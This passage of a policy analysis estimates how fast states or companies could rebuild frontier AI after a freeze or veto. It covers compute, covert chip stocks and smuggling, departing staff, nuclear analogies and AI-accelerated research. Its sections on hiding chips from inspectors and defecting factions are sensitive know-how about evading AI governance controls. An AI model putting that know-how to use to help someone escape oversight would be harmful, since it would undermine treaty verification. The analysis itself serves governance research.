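A freeze on training fixes a model's weights, but people can still find ways to get more out of the model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three main sources of such "non-model gains". It defines these as improvements that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training.

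An inference gain comes from using more computation on each answer, either by letting a model reason for longer or by having it make many attempts and combining the best parts. Goemans and colleagues cite a small Qwen model that matched much larger reasoning models with a new method of combining attempts. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. So a party with an open model might, within limits, match a locked-up closed model by running its own for longer.

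A systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as search tools, software for testing code, or a program that coordinates several copies. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such system to find a previously unknown security flaw. These additions tend to cost little compared with pre-training, and once somebody publishes a good design, anyone with a suitable model can use it.

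The third source, asset gain, is access to something the developer never had, such as secret data on dangerous pathogens or a government's collection of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues mention research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training computation would. They acknowledge that the gain from secret assets is very hard to estimate. Few organisations have such assets, but those that do include the governments that would sign an AI treaty.

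Under a veto, R can shrink even while everyone obeys the rules. Suppose a council freezes all models at a level where none can plan a serious cyberattack without expert help, and inspectors confirm it. Two years later, somebody publishes a better way to coordinate several copies of a model, and a frozen model can now plan such an attack unaided. Without any new training, R for that capability has fallen from the time needed to build a better model to the time needed to install some software. Such methods also raise the open-weight floor.

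The objection that the underlying model still sets the main limit has some merit. More computation per answer did little for language models until developers trained them to reason at length, so a model frozen before that change would have gained much less. Goemans and colleagues accept that controls on models remain useful, but they also expect complex tools to add more as the underlying models get better. If they are right, a freeze at a high level of capability would leave more room for later gains than a freeze at a low one.

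The three kinds of gain would also respond differently to controls. Running a model ten times as long takes about ten times the computation, so a limit on chips restrains inference gains, but it does much less to restrain gains from clever software or a secret database. Goemans and colleagues note that developers have begun to replace the question of what a model can do with a more specific one: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" Anyone estimating R for a frozen model would have to ask the same question, and ask it again whenever the tools improved.

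## Compute: how soon enough chips could be running

Compute can delay a rebuild while the party gets enough chips running and, if it has no copy of the weights, then again while it trains a new model on those chips. The training time is easy to calculate, at least for a single run.

### How long one training run takes

Training time is the total amount of work divided by the rate at which the chips do it:

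training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is well below 100%, partly because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes 40%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak speed of a cluster of 200,000 H100s and similar chips at 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 10¹⁵ per chip.

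Suppose a party has 500,000 such chips and plans a run of 10²⁷ operations. That is two and a half times the estimated size of the run behind xAI's Grok 3, the largest known run in mid-2025. Then

10²⁷ ÷ (500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 5,000,000 seconds ≈ 58 days

With a million chips the run would take 29 days. A run of 10²⁹ operations on the original 500,000 would take almost 16 years.

Chips also run faster when they store numbers less precisely. The figure of 10¹⁵ is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which the major laboratories now often use in training. A developer that could use 8-bit numbers throughout would finish the example run in 29 days with the same number of chips.

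Analysts usually count capacity in H100-equivalents so they can add up different kinds of chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Two clusters with the same total may perform quite differently, because peak speed doesn't account for factors such as memory and software.

### Why the final run is the smaller part of the job

The 58 days cover one run that works the first time. They leave out smaller test runs, recovery from failures and post-training. Some tests depend on the results of earlier ones, so extra chips can't remove all the waiting. Berg and Ho think this may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train and needed far more human effort than expected.

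OpenAI's chips give a rough idea of how much computing all this takes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and split them roughly evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training. Half of them, running for a year at 40% utilisation, could do about 10²⁸ operations, enough for ten runs like the one in the example. OpenAI probably did less than that in 2025, because it had only 386,000 in 2024 and added the rest over time. The split also doesn't separate final runs from experiments. Still, a laboratory that needed computing only for an occasional final run would have little reason to give half its chips to research.

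So 58 days is much too short an estimate for a party that has lost its records and staff and has to repeat the experiments.

### Renting chips that are already running

A company that loses its chips may be able to rent computing instead of building a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of the computing they use from cloud companies. A veto holder could therefore cut them off by ordering their suppliers to stop serving them, but the companies could recover quickly by finding another supplier.

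Anthropic made such a move in 2026, though no veto was involved. On 6 May it announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, and expected to have access to more than 300 megawatts of computing within the month. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the site at 276,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that Anthropic was using it by 1 June. At 40% utilisation, the site could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 105 days.

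So a large developer can take over a cluster of that size in less than four weeks, plus however long the negotiations take. A vetoed company would also need the cluster's owner to be willing to defy the veto or to be outside the veto holder's reach. There aren't many candidates. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The US government could probably close off most of the rental market by dealing with those five, but a company board or a small group of partner states could not.

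### How fast companies have built large clusters

Colossus 1 also holds the record for construction speed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX later bought, began work in late April 2024 and had 100,000 H100s in place by early September. xAI and Nvidia say construction took 122 days, and Lockwood cites Nvidia's claim that training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. This construction record is probably the basis for the four-month notice period that Finke recommends.

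xAI started with an empty factory, so it didn't have to put up a building. Some weeks after the official completion, Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone* reported that all 100,000 chips had only just run at the same time. Even so, the whole process took less than six months.

Some later sites are much bigger. The table shows how long three projects took to reach various sizes, and how long a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at each size, assuming 40% utilisation. The dates and capacities come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) for the second Memphis site and *Huawei Horinger* (2026) for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

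| Site and date reached | H100-equivalents | Months to build | Months for the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | 278,000 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Horinger, June 2025 | 19,000 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 34 | 12 | 46 |

For a run of this size, the middle-sized cluster in the table would produce a model soonest, at 11 months in total. Colossus 1 was ready first but would need most of a year for the run, and waiting for all of Colossus 2 would add more time than the extra chips would save. A party planning a larger run would do better to wait for more chips.

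These dates are approximate because Epoch AI infers them largely from satellite images of cooling equipment and construction. Epoch AI reports that its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The count also begins when construction becomes visible. R begins earlier, with the decision to rebuild, and a builder has to find a site and order chips before construction starts.

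xAI is unusually fast. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Colossus 2 took six months to reach 200 megawatts, while comparable clusters built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the typical time for a site like Colossus 1 is one to two years, and for one of more than a gigawatt, one to three. Anyone estimating R for a party without xAI's experience should probably start from those ranges.

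### What limits the speed

World chip production is now large enough that it wouldn't be the main obstacle to a cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, a single supplier produces enough for the cluster in about three weeks. The difficulty is getting the chips, because other customers have already ordered most of the supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under growing strain, from processors to memory and packaging. A vetoed buyer would also need a seller whose government allowed the sale.

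Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint on the growth of the largest clusters, since a leading site in 2030 might need nine gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. xAI avoided waiting for a grid connection at Colossus 2 by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner. Local politics can also stop a project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has one of its sites, has banned future data centres.

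A determined government could remove some of these obstacles. Berg and Ho considered an American national project that would buy or pool 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. It would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They concluded that the government could supply this by giving the project first claim on electricity from power plants already due to open, so chips would run short before electricity did. They assumed ample money and political support, and acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips. A company in breach of a veto would have none of these powers, so getting permits and electricity might delay it for a year or more even if it had the chips.

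### The American and Chinese starting positions

The United States starts with far more compute than China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap between individual sites is wider. Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

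China is unlikely to close the gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's output. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese chips also have weaker software, so developers prefer to train on Western ones when they can get them.

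Electricity is less of a problem for China, which produces more of it than the United States. TIME describes Chinese AI as limited by chips for now, with energy becoming an advantage if chip supply improves. But construction isn't especially quick. Huawei's buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average to go from the start of the shell to near full capacity. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that DeepSeek is planning a one-gigawatt site that would use Huawei chips, but that even part of it may not open until late 2027 or early 2028.

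These comparisons matter a great deal in a race, but a rebuild needs only enough chips for its target. By the end of 2025 China had legally bought or produced about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and had probably smuggled in another 660,000. Running together at 40% utilisation, all of these chips would do 10²⁷ operations in about 15 days. The government could not realistically put them all on one run, because they belong to many owners, sit in many places and are already in use, but even a quarter of them would finish in two months. If China left an agreement with its chips intact, it could therefore start a run of that size without building anything first.

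This is even more true of the United States. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. Berg and Ho think pooling American compute would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. A state's R can therefore be much shorter than that of any company on its territory.

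### How much a state could keep outside an agreement

The calculations so far assume that a party can use its chips openly. Under a treaty with inspections, the important quantity is the stock of chips a state could hide from inspectors.

The most detailed public estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. In it, the United States makes only good decisions but China cheats whenever it would benefit, so the group had to estimate how much cheating was possible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, outlines the method.

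To estimate the most AI chips a cheating state might have, the group starts with all those in the world, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. It then subtracts those the two governments could locate. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to most of the others. By Astral Codex Ten's account, the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, leaving at most 1.5% for a cheating state.

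The group's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and both sides were competent. The group puts 80% probability on that range. Its median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody discovers the project later. In the scenario itself, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

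The cluster in the first example also has half a million chips, so the covert project could do a run of 10²⁷ operations in 58 days, or in 19 days with the median stock. Yet Astral Codex Ten reports that the covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. That would take much longer because getting from repeating a run of a known size to building superintelligence would require a great deal of research, and the covert project would have few chips for it. About half of the scenario's 200 million chips go to AI research and development, 200 times as many as the covert project has.

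The covert project's staff could use methods that leak out of the legal projects, so that ratio doesn't make the project 200 times slower. The AI Futures Project wants progress under the deal to come mainly from more chips rather than better methods, because a covert project can copy a method but not a data centre. The assumption about how much would leak anyway is one of the estimate's weaker points. If someone discovered how to do the same research with a hundredth of the computing, 500,000 chips would support much more research. The group's members disagreed about covert projects while writing, and they still regard the results as very uncertain.

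### What chip smuggling adds to the estimate

The smuggling of American chips into China offers a partial check, because it is a case of a large stock building up despite controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure blends two estimates. The first, about 530,000, adds up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted, then scales up for undetected cases. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handled.

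The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. The researchers considered values from 10% to 80% and chose a middle value of 25%, partly by comparison with tax evasion.

The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, twice the upper end of the AI Futures Project's range. That doesn't necessarily make the range too optimistic, because the smugglers faced only American export controls, and selling the chips inside China was legal, whereas Plan A has both governments auditing factories and data centres. The world's stock is also growing fast, so the same 660,000 would be only 0.3% of the scenario's 200 million, which is within the range.

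The absolute number may be more useful here. Smugglers have probably already moved more chips than the 500,000 in the scenario's covert project, despite a system meant to stop them. Inspectors under an agreement signed in the next year or two would have to start by finding those chips, and sales records would often lead only to the middleman who diverted them. Until inspectors found them, it would be risky to assume that a Chinese covert project had fewer than several hundred thousand chips.

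### Replacing a data centre that has been lost

If a veto holder seizes or destroys a data centre, the time needed to replace it depends on what survives. No one seems to have published a measurement of how long replacing a large AI data centre takes, so the best guide is how long new ones take to build.

If the building and its power supply are intact and only the chips are gone, replacement could be quick. Nvidia's 19 days from first rack to first training is the best case. Epoch AI allows three months to fit out a finished building at Horinger with servers. For American sites, it uses 150 days from the completion of the roof to the start of operation, which also covers other interior work. These figures apply only if the new chips are ready for delivery, and suppliers might refuse to sell more to an owner whose chips a government has just confiscated.

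If the whole site is gone, the owner would have to build a new one, which typically takes one to two years, though the record is four months. Rebuilding on the same land would save some time, because the owner would have the plans and perhaps a working grid connection. But it might lose more time than it saved if it had to wait again for chips and transformers, or repair the grid after an attack. Financing could also be an obstacle, since Colossus 2 has cost an estimated $35.8 billion so far and lenders might hesitate to fund a replacement that could be lost in the same way.

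Seizing a data centre also shifts the balance between the two sides more than bombing it does, because the government takes the chips from their owner and can use them itself.

The loss of one site matters less if the owner has others. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents are about 4% of what China had at the end of 2025, so a government that lost them could move the work elsewhere long before it finished rebuilding. Similarly, Iran might resume enriching uranium long before it had fully rebuilt its bombed plants. To keep a large state below 500,000 working chips for a year or more, an attacker would have to hit most of its big data centres at about the same time and stop the state from buying or making replacements.

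## Code and staff know-how: what a departing team takes with it

Suppose a dozen senior researchers leave a company after a veto. They have investors and can rent a data centre, but they don't have the weights of their old model. How soon they match that model depends on what they know and which files they kept. Part of what they need is in published papers, part is in the company's secret code and recipes, and the rest is skill that nobody has written down.

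Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper. Such papers save a rebuilder years of research, and a veto can't withdraw them. But they are available to everyone, so they don't put the departing team ahead of any other group with the same chips.

Secret code and recipes give their holder an advantage. They include the training software, the data mixture, the settings for a large run and the records of failed experiments. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has sometimes called its improved methods "compute multipliers" because they get more capability out of the same computing. If a laboratory's secret methods make its training three times as efficient, an outsider with the same chips would need 174 days to train a model that the laboratory could train in 58.

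Code spreads when somebody copies the files. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files before moving to OpenAI. A recipe can also leave in somebody's memory, since a useful setting may fit in one sentence, and a researcher who remembers that an idea failed can save a new employer months of trying it. Developers think such information is valuable. The evaluation group METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

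Tacit skill is harder to copy than code. People who have it can't fully explain it, as with riding a bicycle, and others learn it mainly by working beside them. In AI, it might include sensing early that a training run is going wrong, or judging which of fifty ideas deserves an expensive test. It spreads when people change jobs, so a veto holder can lose it even if every file is secure.

### Could a technology be uninvented?

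The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend so much on tacit skill that the world could lose the ability to make them. If nobody designed or built any for about two generations, the skills might die out with the people who had them, even though the documents would survive. A later government could still get the bomb, but only by reinventing it. Their article is reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

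Part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is that physicists badly underestimated the original job. In a version of their argument for The Independent, they recall that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory's first recruits heard the basic idea of the weapon in five lectures in April 1943. Turning it into working bombs took more than two years and several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

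The attempts to copy the American bomb are closer to what a departing team would face. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the bomb in 1945. No Soviet scientist had worked on the American project, and the copy took four years. The Soviet chief designer asked for 70 people but ended up needing many times that number. Britain had people with experience as well as information. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some helped write a manual from memory. Britain still needed five years, from 1947 to 1952, and by the end its atomic energy programme employed over 5,000 non-industrial staff, compared with fewer than 400 in the first plan.

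These histories don't show how much of the delay came from missing skill. The Soviet Union had to create an entire atomic industry, while Britain had less money for making plutonium and had trouble getting other government bodies to release skilled staff. If Los Alamos experience had been decisive, Britain would probably have been faster than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi also admit that the first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which counts against a strong version of their theory. The cases do show that a good description falls well short of a working product. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still took several years to master it. One American official compared this to baking, where having the recipe doesn't guarantee a good cake the first time.

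An AI developer's code is a better starting point than a diagram of a bomb because a team can run it, though adapting it to a new cluster may take weeks. People working from a bomb diagram must still learn skills such as casting explosives. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that skills can come from neighbouring industries, such as civil nuclear power, and AI has far more neighbouring industries. Under a treaty that banned only the largest training runs, thousands of engineers would keep most of the relevant skills by training smaller models.

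### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s and dismantled the plant in the early 1990s. By the time it decided in 2000 to make more for a refurbishment of the W76 warhead, it had lost almost all its institutional knowledge of the process, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

Engineers had a tentative method by March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) then made the work a top priority, failed again, and succeeded a year later after spending another $69 million. The NNSA dates successful production to spring 2008. Either way, the United States took about eight years to remake a material it had once made routinely.

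Sources disagree about why Fogbank was hard to remake. Congress's auditors blamed "lost knowledge", because the NNSA had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied having forgotten the recipe. It said that any new plant for such a complex material would have run into difficulties, but agreed that the retirements had made things harder. According to an article in a Los Alamos journal, the old ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which a modern cleaning step removed. The original workers had never known they depended on it, so even perfect records of what they knew would have left it out.

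A hidden dependency of this kind is quite likely in AI training, where a model's behaviour can depend on some detail of the data that nobody noticed. But a team that leaves with the actual data and code takes that detail with it. Fogbank's makers had also been gone for years, whereas a team that leaves over a veto was doing the work until it left. The case is therefore more relevant to long freezes than to sudden departures. After ten years without a frontier training run, R might have grown because the experts had retired.

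### How long new laboratories have taken

People have left AI companies to start rivals several times, and their results show roughly what a new team can do with know-how, money and chips. The last column of the table shows the months from founding to a model that competed with the best of its day. Which model first did so is a matter of judgement, so the column gives two dates for Anthropic.

| Group | Founded | Starting staff | Early money | Chips | Months to a model near the frontier |
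|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | 7 founders, all from OpenAI | $124 million in 2021, $580 million in 2022 | Rented, number not public | About 18 (first Claude, unreleased) or 26 (public release) |
| xAI | March 2023 | Elon Musk and 11 others | About $135 million in 2023, $6 billion in May 2024 | About 20,000 H100s for Grok-2 | 17 (Grok-2) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | 11 prominent recruits, plus Meta's existing AI staff | Meta's own budget, plus $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI | Meta's existing fleet, among the world's largest | 9 (Muse Spark) |

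Meta's group was the fastest and started with the most resources. Meta already had the chips, the data and a large engineering staff, but its previous model, Llama 4, had disappointed. It hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, rebuilt its training methods, and released Muse Spark in April 2026, slightly behind the leaders. So nine months may be a fair guess for a party that has everything except the latest training methods and some of the people who know them. xAI had to assemble its computing from nothing and took almost twice as long. Anthropic had much less money, and it held back its first Claude in 2022 partly because it didn't want to start a race.

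All these groups were trying to catch up with models that kept improving, so their times are too long an estimate for a vetoed party that only wants to return to where it was. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Musk registered xAI. When Grok-2 came out 17 months later, it had to compete with much better models than the original GPT-4.

Two other companies show that famous researchers and billions of dollars don't guarantee a frontier model. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It raised $3 billion within a year but had released no model by the end of 2025. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in February 2025 with about 30 people and soon raised $2 billion. Its first product, released in October 2025, helped customers adapt other companies' open models, and two of its co-founders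 returned to OpenAI in January 2026. But neither company set out to copy an existing model as fast as possible, so neither counts as a failed rebuild.

Five groups are a very small sample, and none of them was evading anyone. They openly announced their plans, hired from competitors, raised money from investors and bought chips. A secret project could do little of this. It would have to recruit people without telling them much, and an unhappy researcher might expose the project as well as leave it. But the founders of these companies were supposed to leave their old employers' code behind, and a faction that has decided to defy a veto may take it. The table therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on R. It is better evidence for an open rebuild in a friendly country, where the new laboratory could operate much as xAI did.

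The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that if even a few leading researchers moved to a country outside the agreement, AI projects there would gain out of proportion to their numbers, so its draft treaty also restricts research and some movement of staff. Meta's experience fits that argument, since it hired a small group at enormous cost and improved quickly. But those recruits joined a company with a huge stock of chips. The same people would probably achieve far less in a country with a few thousand.

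### Why old capabilities get cheaper

While a rebuilder is working, better methods reduce the amount of computing that its target requires. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this from models trained between 2012 and 2023. The computing needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range from five to 14. Hence

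computing needed after t months = computing needed today × 2^(−t ÷ 8)

At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years. The 500,000-chip cluster would then finish the run in about a week instead of 58 days.

A later study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), casts doubt on applying that rate to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models became. The earlier estimate implied a total gain of about 22,000 times over the period, but the innovations they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. They could explain most of the rest only through methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, mainly the switch from an older design to the transformer. Progress for small models was therefore much slower than the earlier estimate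 implied.

If they are right, a hidden project with a few hundred chips has gained less from better methods than the leading companies have, while one with half a million chips would have gained much more than the smaller project. Both studies concentrate on predicting text and leave out much of post-training, including distillation from stronger models, which also makes models better.

Researchers find better methods by testing ideas on chips, so a freeze that closed most research clusters would presumably slow the decline. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that a state with little computing could eventually use better methods to cancel out a coalition's advantage, but expects this to take many years. That expectation depends partly on how much of the research AI can do.

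### Can AI replace the missing staff?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up the computers and supervising the training) and research. AI has made rapid progress at both. On one benchmark that tests whether a system can reproduce published results, the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Much of what a departing team has to do is reproduce known results.

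A 2026 report by IFP, an American think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days proposing and testing ideas on an unsolved problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. However, the experiment covered only one problem, and the models could check their score as they worked, whereas there is no such score for deciding what a whole laboratory should work on.

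METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on what happens in a real laboratory. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They measured how fast an index combining many benchmarks had grown since October 2025 and compared that with the preceding 19 months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause.

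The estimate depends on how METR measures progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. As of August, Epoch AI had seen no recent acceleration in its own benchmarking. One reason for the difference may be that outsiders test only public models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the change is much easier to see once the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

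Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the work of each researcher, as Cotra explains. Capability comes from training compute as well as from better methods, and AI isn't making the compute grow faster. The methods must therefore improve two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as people. If both matter equally, then

speed of research ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

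and research that goes two to three times as fast on the same chips requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when everyone works faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

Thomas Kwa, also at METR, reached a lower estimate by starting from the rise in Anthropic's code output, which was about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. If coding used to fill half of a researcher's time, that rise implies two to three times as much research labour. His colleagues disagree about the assumptions, and some of the gap between the estimates may reflect a few months of better models. Still, a factor of ten would have very different consequences for a small team than a factor of three.

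### A small faction with a strong model

Ten researchers who leave with a model that makes each of them ten times as fast would match the labour of a hundred ordinary researchers, and would probably do better, because ten people waste less time on coordination. But if they have only a tenth of the chips that a team of ten would normally use for experiments, the two effects cancel under the formula (√(10 × 0.1) = 1), and they work no faster than ten people with a full supply of chips and no AI. With a hundredth of the chips, they work at about a third of that pace. They also need chips to run the model.

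The formula probably underestimates how fast a team could rebuild. It describes the search for new methods, and a faction that remembers which methods worked can skip most of the experiments. The remaining work is largely engineering, where AI helps most. The shortage of chips would slow a team much more if it tried to go beyond its old model.

A departing faction needs enough people to do the work the model can't. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". With AI at that level, a chief executive who left with the weights and a few loyal managers would still lack the people to do this work. Persuading half a dozen senior researchers to come too might be enough, without the hundreds of engineers who would once have been needed.

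A veto has been easier to enforce when the staff who would do the rebuilding refused to take part. Staff can also make a decision harder to enforce, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when most employees threatened to follow their dismissed chief executive to Microsoft. If a model can do most of the staff's work, their refusal delays the faction less, which weakens this informal check on the people who run AI companies. It also adds a reason to guard the weights, because a strong model, unlike older ones, can help whoever holds a copy work out how to build the next one.

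## Estimating the total rebuild time

A shortage of weights, chips, code or staff delays a rebuild, but the total delay can be shorter than the sum of the separate delays, because a team can hire engineers while it waits for chips. To estimate R, an analyst has to name the target, list the tasks needed to reach it, and work out which tasks must wait for others.

### Choosing the target

In a scenario from Gan, two rival countries agree to freeze AI development for three years when one is six months behind the other. The follower cheats from the first day and passes the leader after 12 months. The leader observes the full freeze, then restarts, and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower falls behind again because once it is ahead it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same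 date and level of capability.

The follower's R is therefore 12 months if the target is the frozen frontier, but more than 39 months if the target is AI that surpasses every scientist. Either could be the right target, depending on what the country wants. A temporary lead might be enough to break into a rival's military networks, but a country that wants lasting dominance might gain nothing by overtaking a rival that later overtakes it again.

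A vetoed leader may only want to rebuild the model it had. The time this would take is the easiest to estimate, because somebody has already built that model and probably kept records. The estimate still needs to specify the date of the target model, because a company whose competitors keep working may not be satisfied with last year's.

Analysts usually estimate how long a capability that nobody has built would take to develop by extending a trend. From 2019 to 2025, the length of software task that AI agents could complete half the time doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues that this trend depended on rapid growth in compute. In its model, task length grows half as fast if compute does. Suppose a dangerous capability requires an AI to handle tasks eight times as long as it can today. Those three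 doublings would take about 21 months at the old rate, but about 42 for a party whose compute grew half as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on only two families of language models, and they call their evidence limited. They also assume that research is held back by a shortage of compute for experiments, not of researchers, which rules out AI speeding up its own development without more chips. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had almost doubled without faster growth in training compute, so this assumption may already be failing, in which case the 42-month estimate is too long.

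### Finding the longest path

Project planners have used the critical path method since the late 1950s to estimate how long a complicated job will take. The planner gives each task a duration and draws an arrow from it to every task that needs its result. Then, working from the start,

finish date of a task = its duration + the latest finish date among the tasks it waits for

R is the date the last task finishes. The chain of tasks that determines this date is the critical path, and only delays on that path delay R. Other tasks have some slack, meaning they can run late without affecting R.

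*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an example of slack. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, used the group's model to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive if a pre-training run were delayed by six weeks while other research continued. The median delay was only two or three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a delay several times as long would be small compared with six weeks.

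A party may also have several plans, such as stealing a copy of the weights or training a new model. Each plan has its own critical path, and R is the total time for the fastest plan the party can carry out.

Durations are uncertain, so each one needs a range. Using the average for every task makes the total too short when tasks run in parallel. Suppose two tasks must both finish before training can begin, and each is independently equally likely to take four months or eight. Each takes six months on average, but both finish in four months only a quarter of the time. Otherwise training waits eight months, so the average wait is seven.

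A veto holder should pay most attention to the low end of the range for R, because the veto fails if the rebuild goes unusually well, even if the average rebuild would have been too slow.

### Four illustrations

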